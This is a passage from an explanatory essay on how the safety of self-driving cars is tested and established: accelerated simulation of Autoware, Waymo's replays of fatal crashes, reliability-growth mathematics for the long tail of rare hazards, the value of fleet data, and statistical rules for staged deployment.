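Feng and colleagues tried their method on a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a highway track and an urban track. The car drove alone, but augmented reality added virtual traffic to what its software received, so it could crash into virtual vehicles without hitting real ones. They report that the trained traffic made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

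The speed-up is relative to ordinary driving in the same simulated traffic, so we can't simply divide Kalra and Paddock's 275 million road miles by those factors to get between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. It gives an answer sooner but doesn't make the simulation more realistic. According to *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, an article from NSF, the US government's science funding agency, the work dealt mainly with road geometry and moving objects, though researchers could add other factors such as weather.

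### The 2026 behavioural assessment

Some of the same researchers have since turned the method into a two-part examination that outsiders could give to any automated car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware.

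The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test. It covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, with dozens of test cases for each. The researchers rate a case's difficulty by how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision, compared with human drivers in recorded traffic, and leave out cases where no driver could avoid one. They run each case three times, and the car fails a skill if it collides even once. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. The table gives some of the results.

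| Situation | Test cases | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the car's lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Another vehicle turning left across the car's path | 99 | 56% | Fail |
| Another vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail |
| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail |
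| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |

The Driving Intelligence Test estimated Autoware's crash rate from about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, with six signalised intersections and three roundabouts. The simulator sometimes made the surrounding vehicles drive dangerously, but only one at a time, to keep the weights manageable. It chose the vehicle with the highest criticality. To calculate a vehicle's criticality, the method multiplies the probability that a human driver would make each possible manoeuvre by the chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash, then adds up the results. The other vehicles drive normally, so they don't affect the weight.

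Autoware crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles, or once every 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 333,000 miles, so Autoware's rate was roughly 1,000 times as high. The estimate is probably too low, because the researchers gave the software the exact position of every object instead of making it interpret camera and lidar data.

The laps also revealed faults that nobody had planned to test for. In one case, a vehicle edging into a small roundabout made Autoware replan its path and then stay stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in particular positions. The researchers reported the bug and Autoware's developers fixed it. In another, the car stopped in the middle of a junction for cross traffic that was facing a red light, because its prediction software didn't account for traffic lights. The simulator was plainly a good substitute for the road for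 finding faults like these. It was also cheap, since the test took about 936 hours on rented cloud computers that cost roughly $1.50 an hour each. Even ten running throughout would have cost about $14,000.

It's less clear that the test could measure the crash rate of a good car. Autoware crashes so often that 32,000 miles of ordinary simulation would produce the 96 crashes needed to estimate its rate to within 20%, so it doesn't require an accelerated method. A car as safe as a human driver would need 32 million miles, and a car like Waymo's many more. Acceleration is essential for cars that safe, but the study doesn't try it on one.

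A better car might also fail in different situations. The method estimates how dangerous each manoeuvre is by using a model of human driving in place of the car under test, so the simulator will rarely create situations that people find easy but the car handles badly, such as the ordinary encounters above. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments, which is one way to address this mismatch.

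Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 on a physical track, where robotic platforms moved a dummy car and a dummy child into its path. The car, running FSD version 12.5.5, a 2024 release, passed all ten cases, five for each of two skills. By the clean-record formula, ten passes rule out only failure rates above 26% at 95% confidence. Each staged test takes time to set up and repeat, so a track is better suited to checking a few simulator results than to measuring how often a rare failure occurs.

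### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

Testers save a lot of effort by assuming a car that passes one case will also pass similar and easier ones. The Behavioral Competency Test makes this assumption explicit by counting each passed case as evidence about the cases around it. In the cut-in example, the researchers set the chance of a hidden failure among those surrounding cases to zero, so the confidence level they calculate is only as reliable as that assumption.

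Li and colleagues tested the assumption on eight open autopilots and found it false for most of them. An autopilot could pass a difficult case but fail one the researchers had ranked as easier. Many could also complete a manoeuvre from one starting point but not from a point partway through it. The researchers conclude that testing can't currently provide strong guarantees, and recommend that developers design autopilots to behave consistently in these respects.

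Their results come from open systems. Commercial ones may be more consistent, but that isn't a safe assumption, because neural networks can respond very differently to similar inputs. Li and colleagues also criticise tests for the opposite error, recording a failure when a simulated driver swerves too suddenly for any car to avoid. The Michigan researchers avoided this error by removing impossible cases.

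Several developers and researchers search for failures without trying to estimate how often they would happen. Zhou reconstructed real two-car crashes in China and varied the speeds, gap and braking in a typical rear-end crash to create 60,480 scenarios for Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Without running all 60,480, a search algorithm found 97% of the scenarios in which Apollo crashed. This helps engineers fix the crashes, but it doesn't give a crash rate, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur on the road. They also all take place on a straight, dry, six-lane road in clear daylight.

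### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo avoided having to invent realistic dangers by simulating real fatal crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) collected records of fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of Waymo's service area. They could reconstruct 72 of them from police reports. They then ran 91 simulations of the approach to these crashes, each with Waymo's software in place of one human driver.

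In 52 of these, the software took the place of the driver who had initiated the crash, for example by running a red light or drifting out of the lane. It avoided all 52 crashes. In the other 39, it took the place of the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of those crashes, reduced the risk of serious injury in 4 and made no difference in 3, when another vehicle hit its car from behind. In one of the 4 crashes with a reduced risk, the impact speed fell from 51 to 29 miles per hour and the estimated risk of serious injury from 29% to 12%.

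The 52 out of 52 result is less impressive than it sounds, because a car that stops at red lights and stays in its lane will almost automatically avoid crashes that began when a driver failed to do so. The study also leaves out any crash that the software might start through an error no human would make. The 32 out of 39 result is stronger evidence, especially because the software avoided 20 of those crashes without an emergency manoeuvre, simply by slowing down earlier or keeping more distance than the human driver.

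Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. They simulated only one version of each crash, although police reports leave speeds and positions uncertain. They left out most of the surrounding traffic, which may have included a van that would have blocked the view. The simulated sensors always performed at their average level. If a sensor normally detects a pedestrian in time but takes two seconds too long in one case in 10,000, a simulation of its average performance will never produce the resulting crash.

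### A model of an attentive driver

Many of the human drivers in those crashes were drunk, so a 2022 follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared the software with a model of a sober driver who is always looking at the hazard. Waymo calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", and acknowledges that no such driver exists, because nobody is always attentive.

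People react faster when a car suddenly swerves towards them than when a danger builds up gradually. To set the model's response time, Waymo's researchers fitted a line relating human response time to how long the hazard took to develop, using recorded conflicts in which drivers had their eyes on the road. The model waits that long, then brakes or steers as an alert person would.

The comparison covers the 16 Chandler simulations in which the software had to respond to an emergency.

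| | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions could easily be luck, but the software also had a lower injury risk than the model in all 16 simulations. The test compares only the last few seconds before a collision. Until the emergency begins, the model drives exactly as Waymo's software did, so it benefits from the software's careful speed and spacing. An attentive human who approached faster would presumably have done worse.

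Waymo uses the same model of an attentive driver to decide whether its software is good enough. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a collision avoidance programme that runs thousands of scenarios, partly in simulation and partly with real cars in staged situations. The scenarios come from crash records, studies of human driving and Waymo's own test miles. The software is judged against the modelled driver, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). Waymo can make the test stricter or more lenient by changing the model's response time, so outsiders need to know which response time it chose to interpret a pass.

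### Simulated worlds

A simulator that relies on replayed crashes and recorded drives is limited to events that have already happened. Recordings also become unrealistic when the simulated car leaves the recorded route, because no camera captured the view from its new position. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a generative model that produces the missing views. It's based on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied set of videos.

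Engineers can change how Waymo's car drives in the simulation, for instance to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic signals and the other road users, or describe a scene in words, including its weather and time of day. The model generates lidar data as well as camera images, so engineers can use it to test the perception software that the Michigan researchers had to bypass. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have detected.

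Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex and a flooded cul-de-sac. Scenes like these may show how the software handles situations it has never encountered, but they help little in estimating a failure rate unless we know how often they occur. If the car fails in a tenth of simulated floods, a tenfold error in the estimated frequency of floods causes a tenfold error in their estimated contribution to the crash rate.

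Most of the danger may lie in ordinary traffic rather than in exotic scenes. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened in normal road conditions with no dangerous behaviour beforehand. To reproduce crashes in ordinary traffic, a simulator mainly has to model how people drive, including how they react to a robotaxi that is more cautious than they expect.

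Waymo describes the generated scenes as highly realistic, but its announcement gives no figures for how often its software behaves the same in a generated scene as in the real one. Waymo could measure this by regenerating thousands of real drives and comparing the results. Realistic-looking images aren't enough, because a small difference in where the software places a pedestrian could turn a near miss into a collision, or the reverse.

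### Comparing simulated and real results

Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic against real crashes. Human drivers in their simulator had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types was similar to that in the city of Ann Arbor. The simulator produces crashes by making drivers occasionally overlook one of the six nearest vehicles. But the method also adjusts how often drivers make each kind of error until the crashes resemble the real ones. The close match shows that this adjustment worked, but it doesn't show that the simulator could predict a crash rate the researchers hadn't already given it.

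Waymo's early simulations are a better test because their results can be compared with years of later driverless driving. The 18 real and 29 simulated contacts in 2019 amount to 7.7 per million miles, while the real contacts alone amount to 3.0. In the records that IIHS reviewed for 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes of any severity in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. The agreement between 7.7 and 7.4 is partly luck, since the software, the cities and the definition of a crash all changed in between, but it suggests that simulating each takeover gave roughly the right rate of minor crashes.

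The Chandler simulations also predicted the pattern of Waymo's later injury crashes. In simulation, the software avoided nearly every crash except those in which it was hit from behind. On the road, Waymo's injury crashes have fallen by 96% at intersections but only 48% for front-to-rear collisions. The software avoided 84 of the 91 simulated crashes (92%), which is close to the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes on the road.

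Deaths fit the prediction less well. If Waymo's cars had 92% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 0.2 would have been expected by June 2026, but there were two. One was in San Francisco, in a kind of crash the study excluded because the Waymo wasn't one of the first two vehicles to collide. In the other, a motorcyclist hit the Waymo from behind, a kind of collision that the simulated car couldn't avoid either. So the simulations were mostly right about the crashes they covered, but they didn't cover every kind of fatal crash.

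### What simulated mileage leaves out

Waymo says its software has driven billions of miles in simulation. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026) writes that simulated mileage has "no technical value" unless the manufacturer explains how simulated miles correspond to real ones. A mileage total doesn't show what the driving conditions were, and a billion miles on an empty simulated highway would be worth almost nothing.

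Sifakis also wants evidence that the simulations cover the range of roads, traffic and weather that a car will meet. Software engineers can check that their tests have run every line of a conventional program, but there's no equivalent list of everything that can happen on a road. He argues that without one, nobody can say when a car has passed enough tests, even if it has passed a very large number of randomly chosen scenarios.

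Importance sampling partly addresses the first objection, because its weights define exactly how each simulated event corresponds to real traffic. It doesn't address the second, because the weights cover only situations that the simulator can produce.

Waymo's recalls show that this problem occurs in practice. Its cars passed stopped school buses, entered closed freeway lanes and drove into flood water despite billions of simulated miles. Waymo had publicly demonstrated a simulated flood two months before the incident that led to the flood recall. Simulating a hazard helps only if engineers also think to test the right version of it, such as a flooded lane on a 40-mile-per-hour road, and recognise the wrong response when they see it.

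The hazards missing from a simulator also limit how many road miles it can replace. Suppose simulation proves that a car's death rate from known hazards is a fifth of the human rate, or 0.22 deaths per 100 million miles. To keep the total below the human rate of 1.10, unknown hazards must cause fewer than 0.88 deaths per 100 million miles. By the clean-record formula, showing this would take 340 million road miles without a death from an unknown hazard, which is more than the 272 million needed without simulation.

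A tester could do this much sooner by counting situations missing from the simulator instead of counting deaths. If the fleet drives 10 million miles without meeting one, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that they arise fewer than three times per 10 million miles on average. If no more than one in 100 of them would kill someone, they would add at most 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, and the total would be about half the human rate. At $3 a mile, the supervised driving would cost $30 million instead of more than $800 million.

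This saving depends on the one-in-100 figure, which is a guess, and on detecting every unfamiliar situation. If a car drives past a stopped school bus because its software misclassified the reason for the stop, it won't report anything unusual. Somebody has to review recordings of apparently normal drives to find these errors.

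## How does a fleet on the road improve the software?

Nobody could watch everything a large fleet records, so developers use software to pick out the moments worth studying. They retrain the driving software on those moments, send the new version to the cars and repeat the process. This can make the cars safer long before they have driven far enough for anyone to measure the improvement in their crash rate.

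### From an odd moment to a new release

A car can't upload everything its cameras see, so a program on board saves a short clip when it detects a sign of trouble, called a trigger. The driver might take over, or the software might detect an object in one frame and lose it in the next. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told a computer-vision conference in June 2021 that his team had written 221 triggers to collect training data for replacing the cars' radar with cameras. They produced a million clips of about ten seconds each, or only about 2,800 hours of video, from a fleet that had already driven billions of miles with Tesla's Autopilot.

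One clip is rarely enough to change what a neural network does, so engineers look for similar cases. At a Tesla investor event in April 2019, Karpathy gave the example of the network detecting a car and the bicycle on its rear rack as two separate objects. Tesla collected more images of bicycles on cars from its fleet, and its staff labelled each pair as a single object. In 2020, Waymo described a tool that instead searches its stored driving logs for objects resembling a given picture.

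Labelling used to be most of the work, but computers now do much of it. Software can sometimes label a frame from what happens next. If a car in the next lane moves in front of a Tesla, the software can go back a few seconds and label the earlier frames as the start of a cut-in. A data centre can also run larger networks than a car can, and use later frames to work out where an object was in earlier ones. In August 2021, Tesla said it had labelled 10,000 clips of poor visibility this way in a week, and that people would have needed several months. People still do some of the labelling, including 300 at Tesla in Utah.

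Engineers then decide how much of each kind of driving to include in the training data. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this, tested by researchers at universities and at Nvidia, which develops driving software for carmakers. The method divides the available data into groups and estimates how much more data from each would improve the driving score. It adds data from the most promising group, then repeats the process. It outperformed other ways of choosing data while using up to 80% less.

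The retrained software has to pass tests before release, including simulations of earlier failures. These simulations show whether an old fault has come back, but they may not reveal a new one. In December 2025, Waymo described a system in which an AI model reviews the company's driverless trips and flags poor driving. Waymo generates examples of better behaviour from those trips, trains the driving software on them and checks the result in simulation, but a release still has to pass the company's safety review.

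### Shadow mode

Developers can also test new software on real roads in shadow mode, without letting it control the car. The software receives the car's sensor data and decides what it would do while a person or an older version drives. Tesla tested its cut-in predictor this way in customers' cars. The cars reported when the predictor expected a cut-in that didn't happen or missed one that did, and engineers added those cases to the training data. The radar project went through seven rounds of shadow mode.

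Shadow mode costs little and doesn't expose anyone to the new software's mistakes. It works well for testing predictions, because a few seconds later the recording shows whether they were right. It is less useful for judging driving decisions. If the new software would have braked half a second later than the driver did, the recording can't show how the car behind or the pedestrian ahead would have reacted. The longer the software's plan differs from what the car did, the less the recording reveals about how that plan would have turned out.

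Differences between the software's choices and the driver's aren't necessarily errors either. If the software's choices differed from those of Tesla's drivers once a mile, engineers would have about 29 million differences a day to sort through, most of them probably harmless.

### How quickly repairs add up

Suppose a car has m hazards, meaning kinds of situation that it handles dangerously. Hazard i causes a failure at random at a rate of pᵢ per mile, and engineers fix it after the first failure. The chance that it hasn't yet caused one after N miles is e^(−pᵢN), so the expected failure rate that remains is

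remaining rate = Σ pᵢ × e^(−pᵢN)

Common hazards add little to this total because engineers have almost certainly found them. Extremely rare ones also add little because they almost never happen. The worst hazard is one with a rate of 1/N, which would cause one failure on average over the distance driven so far. It contributes 1/(eN), where e is about 2.718, and no other hazard can contribute more. Therefore

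remaining rate ≤ m / (eN)

*A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives this limit for software in general. To use it, engineers need to know how many hazards the car started with, but not how often each occurs.

A fleet has to drive about 34 million miles per hazard for the limit to fall to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The table shows how long that would take at Waymo's current 4 million miles a week and at the 29 million miles a day that Tesla's supervised fleet reached in the spring.

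| Hazards at the start | Miles needed | At Waymo's pace | At Tesla's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 million | 8 weeks | 1 day |
| 10 | 340 million | 1.6 years | 12 days |
| 100 | 3.4 billion | 16 years | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 34 billion | 160 years | 3 years |

These distances assume that every failure kills someone, so the developer would learn about each hazard from a death. Most hazards will probably first cause a harmless near miss or takeover. If only one failure in 100 is fatal and engineers notice the other 99, the distance falls to 340,000 miles per hazard. Waymo's fleet could then deal with 1,000 hazards in about 19 months.

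Proving that a car with one hazard is as safe as human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death, so driving 34 million miles doesn't prove it. The limit on the car's death rate after 34 million miles is only an average over two outcomes. In the worst case, there is a 63% chance that engineers have found and fixed the hazard, and a 37% chance that it remains and will kill someone every 34 million miles on average, nearly three times the human rate.

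The calculation also assumes, as Bishop and Bloomfield explain in a later paper, *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002), that engineers notice every failure and fix its cause immediately, without making any other hazard more common. It further assumes that driving conditions stay the same and that no two hazards overlap. If each hazard has to cause d failures before a repair works, the limit becomes m × d/(eN), so reaching the same limit takes d times the distance.

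Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that d, the number of failures engineers need to fix a hazard, can be large. The Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, some after Waymo's November update, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. If every hazard took 24 failures to fix, 34 million miles would become 810 million. That figure is too pessimistic for hazards in general, and the 24 violations didn't all have the same cause, since a remote worker's mistake led to the one on 12 January.

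New releases can also add hazards, as Waymo's did in August 2025. If each release adds one, and engineers fix every hazard after it first causes a failure, the fleet will eventually average one failure per release. Making the new hazards rarer only delays this, because rare hazards stay in the software longer and accumulate. With a release every 11 weeks, Waymo would have one such failure every 44 million miles at its current weekly mileage. A fleet ten times as large with the same release schedule would have one every 440 million miles, so a larger fleet can have fewer failures per mile even if its engineers make just as many mistakes.

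### The long tail

The long tail is the large number of situations that are each very rare but together common enough to matter. Nobody knows how many hazards a self-driving car starts with. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows how much that number matters by comparing two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The table adds what the formula above predicts after a billion miles of testing, assuming perfect repairs.

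| | Car with a short tail | Car with a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of the same kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds found in a billion miles | Practically all | 1% |
| Distance between surprises after repairs | 22 billion miles | 1.01 million miles |

The billion miles make the first car about 22,000 times safer and the second only 1% safer. Halving the second car's failure rate would take 69 billion miles, or six and a half years of driving by Tesla's fleet at 29 million miles a day. The Bishop and Bloomfield limit is too weak to be useful for the second car. With 100,000 hazards, it guarantees an average of at least 27,000 miles between surprises after the test, but the car already averaged a million miles before the test.

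A developer can tell the two cars apart much earlier by checking how often surprises repeat. After 100 million miles, each car has had about 100 surprises. The short-tailed car has met about 63 different kinds, 37 of them exactly once, while nearly all of the long-tailed car's surprises have been of different kinds. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the share of events whose kind has been seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. That chance is about 37% for the short-tailed car and nearly 100% for the long-tailed one. Companies could publish this figure from their own incident records, and it would be far more informative than total mileage.

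Koopman now believes that real roads have a very long tail of rare situations. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a newsletter article, argues that their number is practically infinite because ordinary things combine in so many ways. For example, a car should stop at a stop sign and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign. A network trained on plenty of signs, poles and people may not have learned to tell these two cases apart.

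Retraining may also fail when engineers know the problem. Koopman cites a Wired report that a school district tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses. To explain this, Koopman speculates that bad behavior is hard to remove from end-to-end networks, which learn to turn sensor data directly into driving, because engineers have to guess which new training examples will change it.

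A car that faces 100,000 kinds of surprise may not need 100,000 repairs. If it learns to slow down for any large object it can't identify, it may become safer around thousands of objects that no engineer has considered. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post that uses self-driving cars as an example, therefore takes the long-tail argument too far when it concludes that gradual improvement can't handle long tails at all. Koopman's example shows how bad a long tail could be if fixing one hazard never helped with another, but it doesn't establish that real cars face one that bad.

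This does require the car to detect when a situation is unfamiliar. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post on Koopman's blog, says cars will need that ability to stay safe in situations they haven't trained for. Robotaxi companies already depend on it when their cars ask remote workers for help. Koopman considers this an admission that the companies can't train for everything, but not a bad solution if they do it safely. The car has to detect when it needs help, and the worker has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to help, and give the right answer.

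Waymo's 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes suggests that a company can make its cars much safer than human drivers in most respects without first finding every rare hazard. Waymo's recalls suggest that it has yet to find many of them. Koopman thinks catching enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

### A march of nines

In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy described the slow progress of self-driving in terms of "nines" of reliability. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said. He roughly estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

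Karpathy didn't define what has to succeed 90% of the time. If it is a mile of driving, one nine means a failure every ten miles. By that measure, human drivers are at nearly six nines for airbag crashes and nearly eight for deaths. A car could therefore seem almost perfect to a passenger and still lack most of those nines.

Under the Bishop and Bloomfield limit, the guaranteed failure rate is inversely proportional to the total distance driven, so the total must grow tenfold for each new nine of reliability, even if each nine takes the same amount of work. Tesla's total supervised miles grew from 6.4 billion to about 17 billion in the year to November 2026. If the total kept growing at that rate, it would increase tenfold every two years and four months, enough for about two more nines in five years.

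But the fleet can't grow like that for long. Two more nines of reliability would take a total of 1.7 trillion miles, about half the distance driven in the United States each year. If Karpathy is right that the work per nine stays constant, engineers will have to learn far more from each mile, or from simulation.

### What more data has bought

Besides revealing individual faults, more driving gives a neural network more examples to learn from, which can improve how it handles many situations at once. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured this at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained 84 networks of different sizes to predict from five seconds of traffic how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The training data came from 5.6 million miles that Waymo's safety drivers drove manually, which the researchers had filtered to keep a varied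 and interesting set.

The prediction error fell roughly as a power law of the computing used for training, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing removed about the same fraction of the error, provided the network and the dataset both grew at the best rate. For every tenfold increase, the best network had about 4.3 times as many parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computing, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The researchers suggest that driving networks need more data for their size because so much driving is uneventful.

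The gains were starting to level off at the largest budgets. A power law with a fixed minimum error fitted the results better than one that continued towards zero. The researchers suspect that the main causes were the limited dataset and simplified inputs, though road users may also be partly unpredictable however much data a network has.

A network that predicts well may still drive badly, because a small mistake can put the car in a position that the recorded driver never reached. The researchers therefore adapted their networks to drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, in traffic that could react to it. They counted a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much more or much less distance than the human driver had. Networks trained with more computing failed less often. Several earlier studies had found that networks with better scores on recorded driving didn't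 drive better in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that the results differ because those studies compared networks with different designs, whereas their own networks differed mainly in scale.

The study counted failures only in simulation, and its count combines collisions with driving too timidly or too boldly, so it doesn't show that better predictions meant fewer crashes on the road. It also doesn't isolate the benefit of more miles, because computing, data and network size grew together.

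Waymo's public record doesn't settle the question either. The reduction in injury crashes has barely changed since mid-2025, but the software may have improved a good deal without much effect on that figure, because other drivers probably cause many of the remaining crashes.

Studies of end-to-end networks have also found steady gains from more data. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that Zheng and colleagues found power-law improvements and that Naumann and colleagues found roughly log-linear ones, meaning that each doubling of the data raised the score by about the same amount. Zheng and colleagues used 4 million examples from 30,000 hours of driving, according to Baniodeh and colleagues. They also found that adding rare scenarios worked better than adding scenarios at random, according to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026). These studies measured performance on recorded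 drives and in simulation, so they can't show how many road crashes another billion miles would prevent.

### Does the largest fleet win?

Tesla has by far the most supervised miles. Its fleet was adding 14 million a day at the start of 2026 (Electrek, *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles*, 2026) and about 42 million a day in August, when its total rose from 13 billion to 14 billion in 24 days (Basenor, *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, 2026). Waymo has by far the most driverless miles, but drives only about 570,000 a day.

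A larger fleet helps most with very rare hazards. At its August pace, Tesla's fleet would encounter a once-in-a-billion-miles situation every 24 days, while Waymo's would encounter it about every five years. Tesla's drivers also provide useful corrections when they take over. A takeover marks the moment when something may have gone wrong, and the recording of what the driver did instead can give the network a better example to copy.

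Developers learn different things from driverless miles because the car has to deal with the consequences of its own choices, such as stopping in an awkward place or confusing the driver behind. A Tesla owner would usually take over before it got that far, so Tesla's fleet would record fewer examples of the software recovering from such situations.

Tesla's cars have driven more miles than Waymo's, but so far Tesla doesn't have the better driverless record. Its owners still have to supervise their cars, and its early robotaxis crashed more often than human drivers. This shows that a huge number of supervised miles wasn't enough by itself. It doesn't show that Tesla's data are useless, because its driverless service is much newer than Waymo's and seems to be improving.

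Sensors are one possible reason. Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tesla relies on cameras, so its software has to learn to judge distances that Waymo's cars can measure directly. Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's programme, told Patel that Waymo's many sensors gave it an early start, but that Tesla's approach was more scalable. He acknowledged that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

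Waymo's detailed maps and limited service areas also make the task easier. The maps show where lanes and traffic lights should be, though not construction that began last night, and Waymo's engineers can concentrate on the problems of a few cities. Tesla's owners drive almost everywhere, which gives Tesla more variety but also many more situations that its software must handle. Even so, Tesla seems to have needed some of the same local preparation in Austin.

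Raw mileage may not be the scarce resource. Tesla's fleet covers the 5.6 million miles in Waymo's scaling study in less than five hours, and Waymo's cars now cover that distance in about ten days. Nvidia's results suggest that well-chosen data could be as useful as up to five times as much data chosen less carefully. Waymo's cars can also learn from the human drivers around them. Baniodeh and colleagues found that a network learned as much from 10 miles of watching other road users as from two or three miles of human driving in Waymo's own vehicle. If this holds for driverless trips, the network could learn about as much from the 4 million miles Waymo's cars drive each week as from a million miles driven by its safety drivers. However, the researchers collected all their data with Waymo's sensors, and warn that recordings from other vehicles might not work as well.

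Developers can also create training data without driving. In self-play, copies of the driving software learn by driving in the same simulated traffic. Apple researchers reported in 2025 that software trained this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, with no human driving data, performed very well on several standard driving tests. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies the idea to end-to-end networks. Another approach is to learn more from each real clip. *DriveVLA-W0* trains a network to predict future camera images as well as how to drive, so the network can learn a lot even from an uneventful clip. Both approaches could reduce Tesla's advantage, but software can learn about school buses in simulation only if the simulator includes them and their rules.

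The value of Tesla's extra miles depends on how quickly the benefit of more data shrinks. Its 17 billion supervised miles are about 57 times Waymo's 300 million driverless ones, or nearly six doublings. If each doubling cut failures by 10%, the extra data would leave 54% of the failures, and a rival could more than make up the difference with a better sensor that halved its own. If each doubling cut failures by 30%, only 12% would remain, and a rival would struggle to catch up by other means.

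Tesla could measure this directly by training the same network on 1%, 10% and 100% of its selected clips, then comparing how often drivers have to take over from each version on the same roads. This would show how much the extra data improved supervised driving, but not how often each version would crash without a driver.

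## How is deployment decided before the proof is complete?

Kalra and Paddock concluded that even with better test methods, nobody may be able to establish how safe self-driving cars are before the public starts using them. They recommended pilot studies as a step between testing and widespread use, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. They also wanted regulators to plan for changing their rules. A regulator would use pilots to learn how the cars perform, have a safety board review the results on a fixed schedule, and tighten or relax the requirements in response.

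### Expanding in stages

Staged deployment limits how much harm an unsafe car can do before anyone notices the problem. A company might start with a few cars in one district, at low speeds and in dry weather. According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo sets similar limits each time it approves a software release. The approval covers the conditions in which cars may use the new software, how quickly it spreads through the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive and how to divide those miles between cities.

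The stages work as an experiment only if the company decides in advance which results would let it expand and which would make it stop. Suppose it starts with 100 driverless taxis that each cover 150 miles a day, and plans a review after 2 million miles, or about four months. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 7.5 over that distance. A car 80% safer than human drivers would average 1.5, and a car twice as dangerous would average 15. The table shows how likely each car is to be stopped under three possible rules, calculated with the Poisson formula.

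| Halt the service at | Car 80% safer than human drivers | Car as safe as human drivers | Car twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5th injury crash | 2% | 87% | 99.9% |
| The 8th | 0.02% | 48% | 98% |
| The 13th | Almost never | 4% | 74% |

Halting at the 13th crash means waiting for 95% confidence that the car is worse than human drivers, and this rule would fail to stop a quarter of the cars that are twice as dangerous as human drivers. Halting at the fifth crash puts the burden of proof on the company. A company that believes its car is 80% safer has little reason to object, because a car that safe would have only a 2% risk of being halted unnecessarily.

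The company also needs a threshold for expansion, such as two or fewer injury crashes. With that threshold, a car no safer than human drivers has a 2% chance of qualifying, and the 80% safer car has an 81% chance. After three or four crashes, the company would repeat the stage with the same number of cars.

A larger fleet leaves less time to react. A thousand cars would cover 2 million miles in 13 days. If they were twice as dangerous as human drivers, they would have slightly more than one injury crash a day. If injury reports took a week to reach the people in charge, about eight more crashes would follow the fifth before the service stopped. With 100 cars, fewer than one more would follow on average.

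The rule also has to cover what happens after a halt. If a company could make a small change and restart the count each time, a car no safer than human drivers would have about a 20% chance of passing within ten attempts. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence that the company has fixed the cause of the halt.

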